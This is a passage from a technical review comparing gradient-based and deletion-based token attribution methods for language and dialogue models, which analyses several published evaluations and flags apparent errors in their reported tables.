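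$$A^{\mathrm{Fisher}}_i=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\big(u_1^{\top}h\big)\big\rVert_2$$

It takes one backward pass, as gradient × input does.

A toy case shows why this might suit dialogue. Let $h$ have two coordinates, and suppose the model gives "Sorry" and "Apologies" probability 0.45 each and "Great" 0.10. Their rows in $W$ are (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0). The first coordinate separates the apologies from "Great", and the second separates the two apologies from each other. The matrix $F$ then has 0.36 and 0.036 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $u_1$ is the first coordinate, and the Fisher score credits the history words that made the model apologise. By contrast, the gradient of the log-probability of "Sorry" with respect to $h$ is (0.2, 0.2), which gives the wording as much weight as the decision to apologise. If sampling produced "Sorry", attributions for that token would partly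 explain a choice between synonyms.

This depends on similar words having similar rows. If the second coordinates were 1 and −1 instead of 0.2 and −0.2, the leading direction would be the choice of wording, and the score would not reflect the decision to apologise. Real models also have many relevant directions. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the leading direction accounted for only about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, and the first ten for about 65%. Using 256 directions still improved the deletion score only slightly, and it required 256 times as many backward passes.

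*Jacobian Scopes* also proposes a temperature score, which tracks the length of $h$ and thus the model's confidence. For each model and dataset, the paper compares the best of its three scores with the better of IG and gradient × input. Its own score wins significantly in ten of twelve cases, by 0.03 to 0.16, and loses to IG in one, Gemma-3 4B on translation. Picking the best of three on the same passages used for the significance test exaggerates the evidence somewhat. A bigger limitation is that neither dataset is open-ended like a conversation. The test measures the log-probability of one correct word, and LAMBADA's passages were chosen because they determine that word. The test therefore doesn't establish that the Fisher score suits replies with many good continuations, though the idea is reasonable.

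The score also can't replace IG for every purpose. It has no sign, doesn't divide up a difference in score, and can't explain why the model wrote "Sorry" instead of "Apologies".

### Tests that include GradientSHAP

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) had earlier compared all three gradient-based methods on three GPT models and three OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The paper's own method repeatedly picks 30% of the input tokens at random, replaces them with words that RoBERTa predicts from the context, and records how far the probability of the target token falls. If it falls, the replaced tokens gain importance and the others lose it. The process stops once the method can replace the least important 70% of the tokens and the target is still among the model's top three predictions.

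The tasks were completing a sentence that depends on a distant word, answering questions about short stories, and continuing a biography. Zhao and Shan report that their method was consistently more faithful than seven others, including IG with a zero baseline, GradientSHAP and gradient × input. The models are now old and the prompts averaged only 35 to 50 tokens, but the study introduced a softer kind of deletion test for generated text that later work has adopted.

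The softer test sets each coordinate of a token's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the token's attribution, instead of blanking the whole token. A token with an attribution of 0.9 loses about 90% of its coordinates. A second version keeps each coordinate with that probability, to check whether the important tokens are enough for the prediction. Both versions depend on the size of the attributions as well as their order, so two methods with the same ranking can get different results. Attributions can also be negative or greater than 1, so they first have to be converted into probabilities.

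*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to six newer models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The paper's own method, also called Noiser, finds how much random noise it can add to each token's embedding before the prediction changes. It then adds noise at the lowest of these levels to one token at a time and records the fall in probability.

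They used factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", the distant-word task, and biographies that the model continued for ten tokens. These are the averages over the six models. Each is the logarithm of a method's score divided by the score of random attributions, so zero is no better than random:

| Method | Facts | Distant word | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
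| IG | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Sequential IG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

On average, gradient × input is again slightly ahead of IG, and GradientSHAP is level with IG or behind it, but the results vary widely between models. On the distant-word task with Llama 3 8B, IG scored 3.72 and GradientSHAP 0.77, but GradientSHAP scored about twice as high as IG on the same model's biographies. IG was ahead of GradientSHAP in ten of the 18 combinations of model and task.

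The middle column probably contains an error. For eight of the ten methods, the scores on the two Gemma models are identical to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely for models of such different sizes. Without one of the duplicate columns, IG averages 2.44 and gradient × input 2.36, so their order reverses. The result for the distant-word task therefore doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

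The scores for Sequential IG and occlusion are also puzzling. With matching settings, the two methods should give nearly the same word scores, apart from a common scaling factor, so the gap between 2.55 and 3.67 on biographies must come from settings such as the replacement token, the number of points, or how the scores are combined and scaled. Differences of this size between IG and GradientSHAP could have similar causes.

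Noiser's large lead may be partly due to the test, since both the method and the test corrupt embeddings slightly and measure how the prediction changes. Sentence replacement had a similar advantage in Walker and Ewetz's deletion tests. Occlusion, which also changes one token at a time but uses no gradients, beats all three gradient-based methods on two of the three tasks.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also ran a second test, which they call a measure of plausibility. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the highest-ranked half of the words in each factual prompt and had it guess the missing word. It guessed correctly for 20% of the prompts when IG ranked the words, 22% with GradientSHAP, 31% with gradient × input and 51% with occlusion. Attention weights from the last layer also reached 31%, although they had done slightly worse than random in the deletion test. A high score doesn't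 show that a ranking is faithful, because a capable model can guess "basketball" from "LeBron James" whether or not the smaller model relied on his name.

### Choosing tokens to steer on

*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) evaluates IG much more favourably and uses its attributions to change a model's behaviour. The target score is the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred answer to the same question, such as a true one and a false one. *GRAINS* then uses IG to select the three tokens that most favour each answer.

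Replacing either group with a baseline shifts the model's internal activations. Nguyen and colleagues collect these shifts over 50 examples, extract their main direction for each group, and combine the two into a vector for each layer. Adding these vectors while the model runs pushes it towards the preferred kind of answer. They compared several ways to choose the tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B and multiple-choice tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a given text (FaithEval). The figures are percentages of correct answers:

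| How the tokens were chosen | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| At random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain gradients | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| IG | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. IG had the best average, though SmoothGrad was slightly better on FaithEval. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that IG gives the most reliable attributions for both language models and models that also process images. But this table covers only one language model and gives no error margins. Their steering method also did well on other models, but that doesn't show that IG chose tokens better than another method would have on those models.

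The table also leaves out gradient × input and GradientSHAP. According to the formulas in the paper, IG multiplies gradients by the difference between input and baseline, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad have no such factor. IG's advantage might therefore come from the multiplication and not from the path. A comparison with gradient × input would have separated the two effects.

### Why the verdicts differ

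In the deletion test, the norm of the plain gradient beat IG in all four comparisons on Llama models, but in the steering experiment, IG beat plain gradients on a Llama model. Several differences between the studies could explain this conflict.

The studies differ first in their goals. Steering requires tokens that separate one answer from another, so Nguyen and colleagues used a contrastive target and kept the signs of the attributions. *Jacobian Scopes* explained a single logit and discarded the signs. IG may well be good at finding words that favour a true answer over a false one, but worse at finding words that affect a particular logit in either direction. A steering vector also combines 50 examples, so errors in single attributions can average out, which doesn't help someone explaining one reply.

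The points on the path differ too. Nguyen and colleagues used only five steps for the language models. With the even spacing in their formula, the first point is 20% of the way from the baseline to the input, which is beyond the region where *Jacobian Scopes* found its largest gradients. Five steps are far too few for a reliable completeness check, but a ranking can be useful without satisfying completeness.

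In a third study, IG with five steps sometimes did no better than a random ranking. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, also used contrastive scores and five steps, with a zero baseline. They fine-tuned Gemma-2b to classify film reviews and news by predicting a label as its next token. They then had another language model rewrite the top-ranked words, rather than blanking them, to change the predicted label. They started with 10% of the tokens and went up to 50%. A better method changes the label with fewer tokens. With one of the three rewriting models, the average percentage of tokens for short film reviews was 33.5% for the gradient norm, 40.5% for gradient × input, 45.7% for IG and 44.6% for a random ranking. On news, all the methods were close to random.

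IG's result may reflect how they made it contrastive. For IG and KernelSHAP only, they divided each of the two labels' attributions by their norm before subtracting one set from the other. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose "cancelled" and "flight" score 4 and 1 for "Sorry", and 2 and 0.2 for "Apologies". Direct subtraction gives 2.0 and 0.8, so "cancelled" ranks first. Dividing by the norms first gives −0.02 and 0.14, so "flight" ranks first. IG and KernelSHAP were also the two methods that did no better than random on film reviews.

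### Blanked inputs are unnatural

Log-probability may fall partly because the blank is unfamiliar, rather than because the word is missing. Comparison with a random ranking controls for this only if the blank itself lowers log-probability by the same amount wherever it occurs.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often altering film reviews made them unnatural. They counted an altered review as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original reviews. With the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, replacing tokens with an unknown-word token made over 97% of reviews unnatural, and replacing them with a mask token made over 93% unnatural. Removing the tokens made between 20% and 81% unnatural, depending on the attribution method used to choose them. Using another language model to rewrite the tokens made at most 11% unnatural.

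For the version fine-tuned as a classifier, no replacement made more than 2.3% of the reviews unnatural. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned, so the first set of figures is more relevant to dialogue. The study didn't test zero vectors. An improbable text doesn't necessarily produce a misleading deletion score, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also found that the ranking of attribution methods stayed consistent across their rewriting models and changed considerably with the other replacements.

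Rewriting has the same weakness as a baseline made of real text. The fall in the target score depends as much on the replacement word, such as "delayed" or "confirmed", as on the original.

### Zero vectors and padding

A deletion test that replaces tokens with zero vectors should favour gradient × input at least as much as IG with a zero baseline, even though that baseline matches the test. With the usual signed sum, gradient × input estimates how the score would change if one token's embedding shrank to zero while the others stayed the same, assuming a constant gradient. Similarly, a test that blanks 5% of the tokens leaves the other embeddings unchanged. IG with a zero baseline shrinks all the embeddings together, so most of its gradients come from inputs quite unlike those in the test.

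The appendix of *Jacobian Scopes* repeats the whole deletion test with padding embeddings instead of zeros. The model still pays attention to the padded positions, so the length of the text doesn't change. The attributions are as before, and only the test is different:

| Model and data | Replacement | Random | IG | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 |
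| | Padding | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 |
| | Padding | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zeros | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 |
| | Padding | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

IG's one clear win and its worst loss both disappear. Gradient × input is clearly ahead in four of the twelve combinations, all on Llama models, and the two methods are within 0.01 of each other in the other eight.

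One of the paper's own scores is still best or tied for best everywhere, as the paper emphasises, but on the Gemma models the padding test hardly distinguishes between the methods. For example, IG, gradient × input and all three of the paper's scores lie between −0.80 and −0.81 on Gemma-3 1B with LAMBADA.

The replacement token seems to matter at least as much as the architecture in IG's win on Gemma-3 4B. The paper explains the win by suggesting that the Gemma models' mix of local and global attention may suit a method that integrates along a path. But IG loses its advantage in the padding test, which uses the same model and the same attributions. IG also did badly with zeros on Gemma-3 1B, which belongs to the same family.

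### Repeated words and long histories

Deletion tests handle repetition badly, as Sequential IG does. Suppose the log-probability of "Sorry" is −1.0 after the same message, "My flight was cancelled. They cancelled it!" Blanking one "cancelled" might lower it only to −1.1, while blanking both lowers it to −4.6. Blanking "flight" lowers it to −2.0, and blanking "flight" and one "cancelled" lowers it to −2.2. Now compare a method that ranks the two copies of "cancelled" highest with one that ranks "flight" first and one "cancelled" second. If the test blanks one word, the second method scores better, because its deletion lowers the log-probability by 1.0 rather than 0.1. If the test blanks two, the first method scores better, with a drop of 3.6 rather than 1.2. Publishing the result for each number of deletions, as well as the average, would reveal such reversals.

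Deleting a percentage of the input works poorly when the dialogue history is long. With a system prompt of 1,700 words, 5% of the input is about 85 words, so a test could delete the user's entire four-word message and 81 other words. Deleting fixed numbers of tokens, such as one, two and five, is more informative.

As with baselines, the markers that show whose turn it is should stay in place. Deleting them could make almost any reply less likely, so a method could do well in the test simply by ranking them first.

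None of these five studies used conversations, and many of their tests concern a single predicted word or a choice between given answers. A test for dialogue would delete words from the history and measure the log-probability of the whole reply the user received, with the reply prefix held fixed. Studies of dialogue have used a related measure, perplexity. The test should use at least two replacements for the deleted words, one of them a natural alternative, and should include both occlusion and a random ranking for comparison. If occlusion finds the influential words more reliably, as it did for the biographies, a gradient-based method is worth using only if it takes less computation or gives better information about words that act together.

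## Tests in which the relevant words are known

The score in a deletion test depends partly on what replaces the deleted words. To avoid this, an experimenter can build inputs whose deciding words are known in advance and check whether the attributions identify them. Yin and Neubig's grammar tests work this way, although their models may not have relied on the marked words. Training a model to depend on particular words removes most of this doubt.

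### Planted shortcuts in classifiers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes how to do this for text classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1. The experimenter copies some of the training texts, inserts made-up tokens that never occur in the original data, and sets each copy's label by a rule. The copies made the training data 20% larger. The paper tested three rules:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
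- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third made-up token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and the one that comes first decides the label.

For rules that involve two tokens, one of the tokens was also added to some ordinary training texts without changing their labels, so the model couldn't rely on that token alone.

Two checks show that the models learned the rules. On test texts labelled by a rule, they were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

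The experiments used single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The models were BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The main measure was precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted. It was calculated on the top token for the single-token rule and on the top two for the other rules.

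The paper compared eight versions of IG, which differ in the target score, the baseline and the number of points on the path. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and rule, their precision was:

| Target score and baseline | LSTM, 100 points | LSTM, 1,000 points | BERT, 100 points | BERT, 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, zeros | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Logit, mask token | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
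| Probability, zeros | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Probability, mask token | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

(The LSTM has no mask token, so the unknown-word token takes its place.)

The number of points hardly mattered, but on BERT the target score and the baseline mattered a lot. For a single planted token in an IMDB review, precision was 0.99 with logits and the mask token, 0.80 with probabilities and the mask token, and 0.59 with zeros. In the toxicity data, switching from logits to probabilities with the mask baseline lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.27. The models are nearly certain of these labels, so the factor $p(1-p)$ may have suppressed the gradients close to the real input. A padding baseline, tested in addition to the eight versions, averaged 0.36 with logits and 0.27 with probabilities. IG also did worse with padding than with the mask token in the deletion tests on film-review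 classifiers.

With a zero baseline, IG on BERT had the same precision as gradient × input, to two decimals, in all nine cases. This was true for both logits and probabilities, with either 100 or 1,000 points. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* concludes that extra steps from a zero baseline make no difference, and such an exact match suggests that the reason is how BERT normalises its input. BERT adds up a token's word, position and segment vectors and normalises the sum before its first layer. If the path shrinks that sum, the normalisation undoes the shrinking, so the output is the same at every point except zero. All the gradients then point in the same direction, and averaging them can't change the ranking.

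Each token's signed score would also be close to zero, as in the earlier example of a score that depends only on a vector's direction. This could be why gradient × input did badly on BERT. However, the paper doesn't specify which vectors the path shrinks. A programming error that computed every gradient at the real input would also produce the same match. The two methods differ on the LSTM, which has no such normalisation.

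On BERT, the norm of the plain gradient was the best method, with an average precision of 0.98, while gradient × input scored only 0.44. On the LSTM, the norm scored only 0.61 and gradient × input scored 0.82. The ranking of these two methods reversed between two architectures trained on the same data, and decoder-only dialogue models have a third architecture. The norm also did worse than the other methods in Yin and Neubig's grammar tests on GPT models.

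The norm may have succeeded on BERT because it is never negative. In IMDB reviews with the context rule, IG with logits and the mask token had a precision of 0.62, but a reader would have had to go down to rank 110 on average to find both planted tokens, compared with rank 2 for the norm. IG often ranked one planted token near the top and the other far down. Its signed sum can cause this by giving a token a negative score. A negative score may sometimes be correct. If "#0" comes first and decides the label, "#1" might still push the model slightly towards label 1, but a low rank for "#1" counts as a mistake in the test.

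These results come from a single training run per model, and the paper did not test GradientSHAP.

### How HETA computes its scores

Pramanik and colleagues tested IG on language models that generate text, using passages in which other language models had marked the relevant words. They did so to evaluate their own method, Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), which computes three numbers for each input token $i$:

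- $M_i$ follows the attention weights through the layers to the position of the predicted token, and multiplies them by the size of the vectors that attention passes on. These values add up to 1 over all tokens.
- $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes when the token's embedding changes. The second derivatives that describe this form the Hessian matrix. The full matrix is far too large to compute, so they estimate $S_i$ with random vectors.
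- $K_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token $i$ masked.

The attribution is

$$A^{\mathrm{HETA}}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma K_i)$$

with both weights set to 0.5. It can't be negative, so it doesn't distinguish words that favour the predicted token from words that oppose it. HETA also needs a masked run for every token, so it is partly a form of occlusion.

The argument for using curvature is that gradients can miss words that matter. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(0,x_1+x_2-2)$, input $(0,0)$ and baseline $(-1,-1)$. IG assigns zero to both features, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would change the output. But the output is zero at both the input and the baseline, so there is no difference for IG to divide between the features. The function is also flat between these points, so its curvature is zero and $S_i$ would be zero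 as well.

Their curvature estimate can miss interactions between tokens, which they say it captures. It changes one token's embedding and records only how that token's gradient responds. If the score is the product $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for "flight" and $x_2$ for "cancelled", the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which doesn't depend on $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$. Both curvature scores are then zero, even though the two words affect the score only through their interaction.

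### Passages with an irrelevant story

The test set has 2,000 passages. Each combines part of a story summary with a piece of science text, followed by a question that the science text answers. In the paper's example, a protagonist returns to her village after a winter storm. The next sentence is about photosynthesis, which "primarily occurs in the leaves of the plant", and the question is where in the plant photosynthesis takes place. Attributions for "leaves", the first token of the answer, should be higher for the science sentence than for the story.

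To score this, Pramanik and colleagues add up the attributions of the marked evidence tokens and subtract those of the story tokens. If $a_i$ is the attribution of token $i$ after rescaling, $E$ is the set of evidence tokens and $N$ is the set of story tokens,

$$\mathrm{DSA}=\sum_{i\in E}a_i-\sum_{j\in N}a_j$$

DSA stands for Dependent Sentence Attribution. They compared HETA with nine methods, including IG but not gradient × input or GradientSHAP. These are five of the ten sets of scores, where higher is better:

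| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi-3 14B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |
| ReAGent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| IG | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |

Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, and ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of removing parts of the context. ReAGent is Zhao and Shan's word-replacement method. Pramanik and colleagues take the negative scores as evidence that gradient- and attention-based methods can't isolate the relevant tokens when a passage contains distractors.

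HETA's scores are impossible under the paper's own definition. The attributions over the two parts of the passage should add up to 1, and HETA's are never negative, so its evidence tokens can receive at most 1 and its DSA cannot exceed 1. (Signed attributions could give a higher DSA, since 5 and −4 also add up to 1.) The appendix repeats this rule, as does an earlier anonymous draft with identical scores, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*. The main text and the appendix differ on whether the sum covers tokens that the method selected or tokens that the annotators marked, but a score of 5.10 is impossible under either version.

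The published scores must therefore come from a different calculation. If that calculation multiplied every method's score by the same factor, the order of the methods would still be right. But on Llama the factor would have to be at least 5.1, which would put IG's true score between −0.06 and 0, close to an even balance between evidence and story.

IG's scores are hard to interpret because the table has no row for random or equal attributions. In the photosynthesis example, the story has 15 words and the science sentence has 13. If the marked evidence is "Photosynthesis" and "leaves", a method that gave all 28 words equal credit would score 2/28 − 15/28 = −0.46. IG's average of −0.34 on GPT-J would be slightly better than that, but the actual baseline depends on the lengths of all 2,000 passages.

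Pramanik and colleagues also report a result on the same passages that is easier to interpret. They compared the marked words with the words each method ranked highest, this time for the whole answer and not just its first token. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of selected words that were marked with the share of marked words that were selected, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over the four models, IG scored 0.49, ReAGent 0.63 and HETA 0.81. These results are better evidence for HETA than the DSA scores, and they suggest that IG found many of the marked words.

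### Position, labels and prior knowledge

The story always comes before the science text, so the test penalises any method that favours early tokens regardless of content. Attention rollout has the lowest score on all four models, possibly because the attention sink makes it favour early tokens. HETA multiplies attention by the size of the vectors passed on, which are typically small at the sink, so it may avoid the penalty without being any better at identifying evidence. Putting the story second in half of the passages would help separate the effect of position from the ability to identify evidence. If IG scored much higher when the story came second, its current low score would mostly reflect position.

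Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, marked the evidence tokens, although the caption of the main results table calls them "human-annotated tokens". The models were told to mark all the tokens needed to answer the question, and a token counted as evidence only if both marked it. Two human experts then labelled 200 of the passages. The experts also marked about 93% of the tokens that both models had marked, and the models had found about 88% of the tokens that the experts marked. The models' labels are therefore a reasonable substitute for human ones.

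But accurate labels of this kind show which words a reader needs, and these may differ from the words the model used. A 70-billion-parameter model has surely learned the common fact that photosynthesis takes place in leaves, so it could answer from the question alone. A faithful attribution would then give the passage almost no weight, but rescaling the passage's tiny scores to add up to 1 would make them look like a strong preference for one part or the other.

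The planted-shortcut protocol guards against this by testing models that never learned the rule. The equivalent check here would be to run each model without the science text and keep only the questions it then gets wrong, but Pramanik and colleagues don't report doing this.

The science text also always contains the answer word. A program that gave all the credit to the passage's copy of the answer would score close to 1, the highest possible DSA, without running the model. The test therefore favours methods that highlight words resembling the output. Replies often share no words with the message they respond to, so success on these passages may not carry over to dialogue.

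### Long-range agreement and soft deletion

A second dataset, Long-Range Agreement (LongRA), comes closer to having a known answer. It contains related pairs of words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", with distracting sentences inserted between them. When the model predicts "Tokyo", it presumably does so because of the distant "Japan". Pramanik and colleagues used LongRA for deletion tests, including the softer kind that only partly blanks each token, rather than for the obvious test of how highly each method ranks "Japan".

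On Soft-NC, one of the soft-test measures, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J, compared with 1.87 for IG and 1.68 for ReAGent. The soft test has six scores for each model, covering LongRA and the other two tasks from Zhao and Shan's study. IG beat ReAGent on five of the six for both GPT-J and Phi-3, but ReAGent was ahead on all six for Qwen2.5. The paper's statement that ReAGent consistently ranks second is therefore wrong.

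In ordinary deletion tests with GPT-J and LongRA, the gap between HETA and IG was much smaller. HETA scored 0.60 and IG 0.52 when the test deleted the highest-ranked tokens, and 0.51 and 0.42 when it inserted them. The size of HETA's advantage depends heavily on the measure, since it is fivefold on one and 15% on another. HETA's use of masked runs probably helps it on all the measures.

The tables also contain signs of error:

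- Four of the nine comparison methods, including ReAGent, have exactly the same six soft-test scores on Phi-3 14B as on Qwen2.5 3B. It is very unlikely that two such different models would agree to two decimals on all 24 numbers.
- On Llama, IG has a Soft-NC of 0.13 on all three datasets, and three other methods also have one value repeated three times.
- One deletion measure is described as the area under the probability curve when the most important tokens go first, with higher values better. Deleting important tokens should make that area smaller, so either the description or the direction is wrong.
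- HETA's DSA on Phi-3 is 4.25 in the main results and 4.85 in an appendix table on running costs.
- Setting every $M_i$ to the same value multiplies all the scores by one number, so it should rank tokens exactly as HETA does without $M_i$. But when the experiment compared rankings for active and passive versions of a sentence, the correlation was 0.61 for the first variant and 0.68 for the second.

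The published description of the experiments also omits IG's baseline and number of path points. In one of the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, changing only the baseline and target score moved IG's precision from 0.59 to 0.99. A result for IG with unknown settings therefore can't show that the method in general fails on language models. Establishing how far HETA really outperforms IG would require an independent replication that states the settings and varies the order of the two texts.

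### Planting a dependence in a dialogue model

The planted-shortcut protocol could be adapted to dialogue more directly than the story passages could. An experimenter could fine-tune a dialogue model on conversations in which the reply starts with "Sorry" whenever the user's message contains a made-up word, such as "zorble". The model should then start its reply with "Sorry" after almost every message that contains the word, and a copy trained without these conversations should not. If both checks succeed, an attribution for the first reply token should rank "zorble" first or nearly first among the words in the dialogue history.

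The planted word should appear at different positions and in different turns to reveal any bias toward early or late tokens. A rule that requires two words, one in each of two user turns, would also be worth planting. In the classifier experiments, gradient × input found the single planted token every time on the LSTM, but its precision was only 0.35 in long film reviews with the context rule.

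## Studies of dialogue replies and their human readers

Tuan and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the important words in a dialogue history. They measured how the chosen words affected the model, and how well people could guess the reply from those words alone. On both measures, a gradient-based method usually did better than a random choice, but clearly worse than methods that remove words and rerun the model. The paper cites the original IG paper for this method but describes no baseline or path, so the method tested may not have been IG.

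### The LERG method

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, a GPT-based one and DialoGPT, on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations about everyday topics. They then explained the reply a person had written rather than the model's own, because a generated reply is only one sample from many possible ones and errors build up as the model writes.

Their own method, LERG (Local Explanation of Response Generation), has two versions. The more successful one, LERG_S, removes random sets of tokens from the history and measures how much it helps to put token $x_i$ back. If $S_r$ is what remains of the other history tokens in draw $r$, the attribution of $x_i$ for reply token $y_t$ is

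$$A^{\mathrm{LERG}}_{i,t}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big[\log P\big(y_t\mid S_r\cup\{x_i\},y_{<t}\big)-\log P\big(y_t\mid S_r,y_{<t}\big)\Big]$$

This is a sampled Shapley value whose payoff is the log-probability of the reply token. It uses no gradients.

Halving a reply token's probability changes its log-probability by the same amount whether the probability starts at 0.60 or 0.02. This matters for dialogue because a human reply contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and a Shapley value based on probabilities would barely reflect the effects on them.

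Tuan and colleagues derive the logarithm from a KL divergence. One step assumes that the human reply has probability 1 given the message, because the dataset has only one reply per message. This is odd because the paper's starting point is that a message has many acceptable replies. But the method doesn't depend on the derivation, since one can choose log-probability as the payoff without it.

They also claim that the scores add up to approximately $\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y)$, the difference that the message makes to the whole reply. This property is completeness with an empty history as the baseline, and it holds for exact Shapley values, which give every subset size equal weight. In the experiments, however, they drew 1,000 altered inputs and changed at most half of the tokens in each to keep them reasonably natural.

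Sampling only sets that keep most of the other words can change the total attribution. Suppose "flight" and "cancelled" raise the log-probability of "Sorry" by 4.0, but only when both are present. Their Shapley values are 2.0 each, for a total of 4.0. If each word in "My flight was cancelled" is instead scored only on sets that keep at least two of the other three words, all equally likely, the total is higher. For "cancelled", three of the four possible sets contain "flight", so it gets 3.0. "Flight" also gets 3.0, which makes the total 6.0, although the ranking is still right.

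The other version, LERG_L, resembles LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered inputs. LERG_L fits the probability of each reply token divided by that token's probability given the full history, whereas LIME fits the probability without dividing it.

### Removing words and keeping only a few

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the model assigns the text a higher probability. On the test conversations, the GPT-based model had a perplexity of 12.35 and DialoGPT had 11.83. A perplexity of 12.35 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% per reply token.

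The first test removes the highest-ranked tokens from the history and divides the new perplexity of the human reply by the old one:

$$\mathrm{PPLC}_R=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log P(y_t\mid x_R,y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $x_R$ is the history that remains. If removing "cancelled" lowered the log-probability of "Sorry about that" from −3.5 to −6.8, the ratio would be $\exp(3.3/3)=3.0$. The second test keeps only the highest-ranked tokens and measures the reply's perplexity, so lower is better.

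The README of *LERG*, the code repository for the paper, has the figures for both tests, though it doesn't name the model:

| Method | Ratio, 10% removed | Ratio, 30% removed | Ratio, 50% removed | Perplexity, 50% kept | Perplexity, 20% kept | Perplexity, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.070 | 1.232 | 1.445 | 13.18 | 16.50 | 17.84 |
| Attention | 1.031 | 1.180 | 1.479 | 13.47 | 15.80 | 16.98 |
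| Gradient | 1.058 | 1.324 | 1.634 | 12.79 | 15.05 | 16.17 |
| LIME | 1.134 | 1.528 | 1.818 | 12.35 | 13.59 | 14.34 |
| SHAP | 1.135 | 1.589 | 1.944 | 12.14 | 12.99 | 13.63 |
| LERG_L | 1.144 | 1.555 | 1.865 | 12.01 | 13.17 | 13.89 |
| LERG_S | 1.201 | 1.804 | 2.215 | 11.57 | 11.91 | 12.43 |

(The README labels the last three columns with an "additive rate" of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. This is presumably the share of tokens removed, because random tokens do worse as it rises.)

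The gradient method did slightly worse than random when the test removed only 10% of the tokens. This is a bad sign because readers of a heat map will mostly notice the few highest scores. With half the tokens removed, the gradient method beat random by 0.19, while LERG_S beat it by 0.77.

The test favours LERG_S in two ways. LERG_S scores words by removing them, as the test does, which usually gives a method an advantage in deletion tests. It also measures the change in log-probability, the same target the test uses, while the SHAP row is a sampled Shapley value based on probabilities. The gap between the LERG_S and SHAP rows may therefore mostly reflect the choice of target score.

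In the second test, the model gave the human reply a higher probability with the half of the history that LERG_S selected than with the full history. Tuan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that LERG_S finds the relevant words and leaves out those that cause uncertainty. But a selection that reproduced the model's behaviour would keep the perplexity close to its original value, not below it. LERG_S gives low scores to words that make the human reply less likely, so it can score better on this test by dropping words that affected the model.

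### What "gradient" meant

For the gradient method, Tuan and colleagues cite the paper by Sundararajan and colleagues that introduced IG. They don't specify a baseline, the number of points on the path, how they combined the coordinates of each embedding, or whether they multiplied the gradients by the input.

The *LERG* README lists the method as "grad(gradient)", which could mean either the plain gradient or IG. The evaluation script runs this method directly, whereas LIME, SHAP and both versions of LERG need a separate script to compute their explanations first. This fits a method that is quick to compute, such as the plain gradient, but IG with a few dozen points would also be quick compared with processing 1,000 altered inputs.

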